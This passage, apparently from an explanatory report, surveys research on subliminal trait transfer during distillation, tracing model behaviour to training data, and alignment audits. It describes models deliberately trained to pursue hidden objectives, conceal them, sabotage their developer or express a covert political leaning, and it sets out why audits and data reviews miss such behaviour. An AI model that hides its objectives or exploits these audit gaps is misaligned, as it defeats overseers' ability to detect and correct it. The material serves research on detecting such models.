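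The effect is fragile in other ways too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the usual method of training the student, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. At one setting, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential, though their model was far smaller and had no post-training.

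Results also vary between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a Ministral model, and their Qwen model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models with a preference for those animals. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further tasks, but in one of them, summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost completely while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

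Researchers also disagree about where in the numbers the signal lies. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, which suggests that their order carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in the OLMo models.

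An ordinary skew is probably less risky than the Trump result suggests, because the teachers in these experiments had an extreme preference and many students were exact copies of the teacher's original model. Olmo 3's Think models learned from other companies' models, and the effect is usually weak in such pairings. The more worrying case is a company that fine-tunes a model on answers from another version of the same model. Testing the student for the teacher's known trait may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that a teacher with one trait can pass on a different one.

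### What a search needs to begin

Several methods can help trace a model's behaviour to its training. They differ in how much the tester has to suspect beforehand.

| Method | Inputs | What the tester must specify first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing output with a corpus | Many answers and a corpus | What to count |
| Matching phrases to documents | One answer and all the training data | Nothing |
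| Influence functions | The model's weights and the training examples | The behaviour to explain |
| Persona vectors | The model's weights and the training examples | The trait to look for |
| Comparing a model before and after training | Both versions of the model | Nothing, if the comparison is open-ended |

Hamilton and Mimno had to decide that names, places and professions were worth counting, though they did not have to suspect lighthouses in particular. Similarly, a count of political positions needs a list of issues, and it will miss any leaning on an issue that is not listed.

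Some newer tools look for patterns without such a list. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches preference data for features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. It rediscovered known biases in reward models, such as headings affecting how factual answers were judged. Most of what it found was structural, like length or the number of list items. In one of the six datasets, none of its 95 candidate features held up. This could mean either that the dataset had no such pattern or that it had one the program could not express. A skew in values could easily be a pattern the program cannot express.

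A language model can also read the data. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 samples roughly 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row fine-tuning set and reports any pattern that might teach bad behaviour. If a pattern occurs in 1% of the set, a sample of 150 rows has about a 20% chance of containing no examples of it. Even when the sample does contain examples, the model may not notice the pattern. In the experiment with trading voyages, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to turn a model against its charter. A sample of 150 would contain about three of those examples, and each would look like an ordinary choice of the cheapest crew.

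### Tracing an answer to its sources

OLMoTrace is a public tool that matches an answer from an Olmo model with the model's training data while the user waits. As described by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) in *OLMoTrace*, it works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which favours long ones with rare words.
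3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

The training data for one model contained 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool builds a sorted index of them in advance, so the search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. GPT-4o rated the top document 1.82 on average, on a relevance scale from 0 to 3.

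OLMoTrace's developers point out that a matching phrase does not show that the document caused the answer. The tool also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code made OLMoTrace rank the true source lower when the passages were long. If a model's answer argued for rent control in different wording from the training documents, the tool would find few exact matches.

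Influence functions aim at cause directly. They estimate how much some behaviour φ would change if a training example z had slightly more weight in training:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the direction the example pushes the model's weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss curves, and H⁻¹ converts the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move. Multiplying by ∇φ shows how much that movement would change the behaviour.

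Testers usually set φ to the model's loss on one particular answer, which is a weakness because the method then tends to return training examples that share that answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead sets φ to the strength of a concept, such as sycophancy, measured along a direction v in the model's internal activity. This makes it easier to find examples that express the concept in different words, but the tester has to name the concept first.

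### Flagging data before training

A persona vector is such a direction for a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. They compare the model's internal activity when its answers show the trait with its activity when they do not. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, also used these vectors to screen fine-tuning data. Each example, made up of a prompt x and an answer y, gets the score

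s = vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a is the model's average activity on the answer and y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. The subtraction matters because training on an answer can change little if the model already answers that way. If a flattering example scores 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer scores 2.8, the example adds only 0.2.

Kowal and colleagues showed that this score roughly approximates concept influence. They tested both on four fine-tuning sets, along with ordinary influence functions and a quicker version of the score that leaves out y′. In each set, half the examples were harmless and half contained something bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by each method and retrained without the highest-scoring ones, which substantially reduced the measured trait in every setting. Concept influence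 did best, and the methods that needed less compute were often about as good as ordinary influence functions.

For 1,000 examples, concept influence took 1,170 seconds, the persona-vector score took 142 and the quicker version took 57. At those speeds, concept influence would take about four weeks to process the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, and the quicker version would take about a day and a half. But the quicker version ignores what the model already does, so it may flag examples that would not change the model.

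*From Data to Behavior* (2026) uses a related method to predict unintended behaviour before any training, based on a model's internal activity on the dataset. The prediction covers the dataset as a whole, so the method cannot identify the examples responsible.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If a tester has versions of a model from before and after training, comparing them can suggest what the training taught. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Minder and colleagues in which a language-model agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. That agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. But a broad skew in ordinary post-training data may not leave the small, readable trace that narrow fine-tuning does.

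In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different planted behaviour, and trained a single add-on that makes any copy report what it has learned. The add-on also worked on copies with kinds of behaviour it had not been trained on.

The add-on worked less well on behaviour that was already in the model the researchers started from. When they planted a behaviour in a copy after building the add-on, the copy reported it in 22% or 26% of answers, depending on the behaviour. When the behaviour was there from the start, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. This is a problem for skews that come from pretraining, because everything built on the base model inherits them and there is no earlier version to compare with.

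### The 2025 auditing experiment

To test whether a full investigation could succeed, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model in 2025 and challenged four teams to find it. The model had learned to give answers that reward models would score highly, whether or not they served the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model and described its training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). The model first read invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, then practised exploiting most of them, and finally learned not to reveal what it was doing.

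The individual habits were as easy to see as unprompted mentions of goblins. The model put chocolate in recipes, wrote whole numbers with unnecessary decimal places, recommended films and urged users to vote. The teams had to work out the objective that connected these habits.

Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. The training documents described the biases, so a good search could find them. The test would have been harder if the data had produced the same objective without describing it.

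Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported a rerun with AI agents in place of the teams. A single agent solved the task 13% of the time, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internal features.

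Every method that relied only on output failed on the rebuilt model, which was based on Llama 3.3. But one internal feature was active both when the model exploited quite different biases, such as adding a film recommendation or citing a country's population, and when it read the documents about them. The teams had to find this kind of connection between the biases. The researchers did not run the game again, so it is unknown whether the feature would have led anyone to the answer.

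### The audits of 2026

AuditBench makes such tests repeatable. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another model writes many varied openings and the target model continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Shenoy and colleagues report a similar 59% for their self-describing add-on.

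One of the behaviours resembles a political leaning. The models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only talk to one easily audited version of the model. Seeing a list of the model's active features, which included some for AI governance and criticism of government, raised that to 8 of 16, and two other tools raised it to 15. The leaning was not hard to confirm once the agent had a reason to ask about regulation.

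Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is generally easy, but forming the right one from a huge range of possibilities is hard, even with good evidence. In one case, the agent had summaries describing a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but attributed this to sycophancy. Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

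An audit may sometimes fail because the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour the auditor is looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen passed a check for their documented behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did.

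Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. But the three models weren't trained to hide their sabotage, and everyone agrees that sabotage is wrong. A model that gives one side of the rent debate an extra argument would be much harder to catch.

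All these audits looked for behaviour that someone had planted, so that the auditor's findings could be checked. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help find planted behaviour may not help with behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviour is easier to find, since narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model. A leaning absorbed from millions of web pages would be more diffuse, and without a known answer the auditor could not tell when to stop looking.
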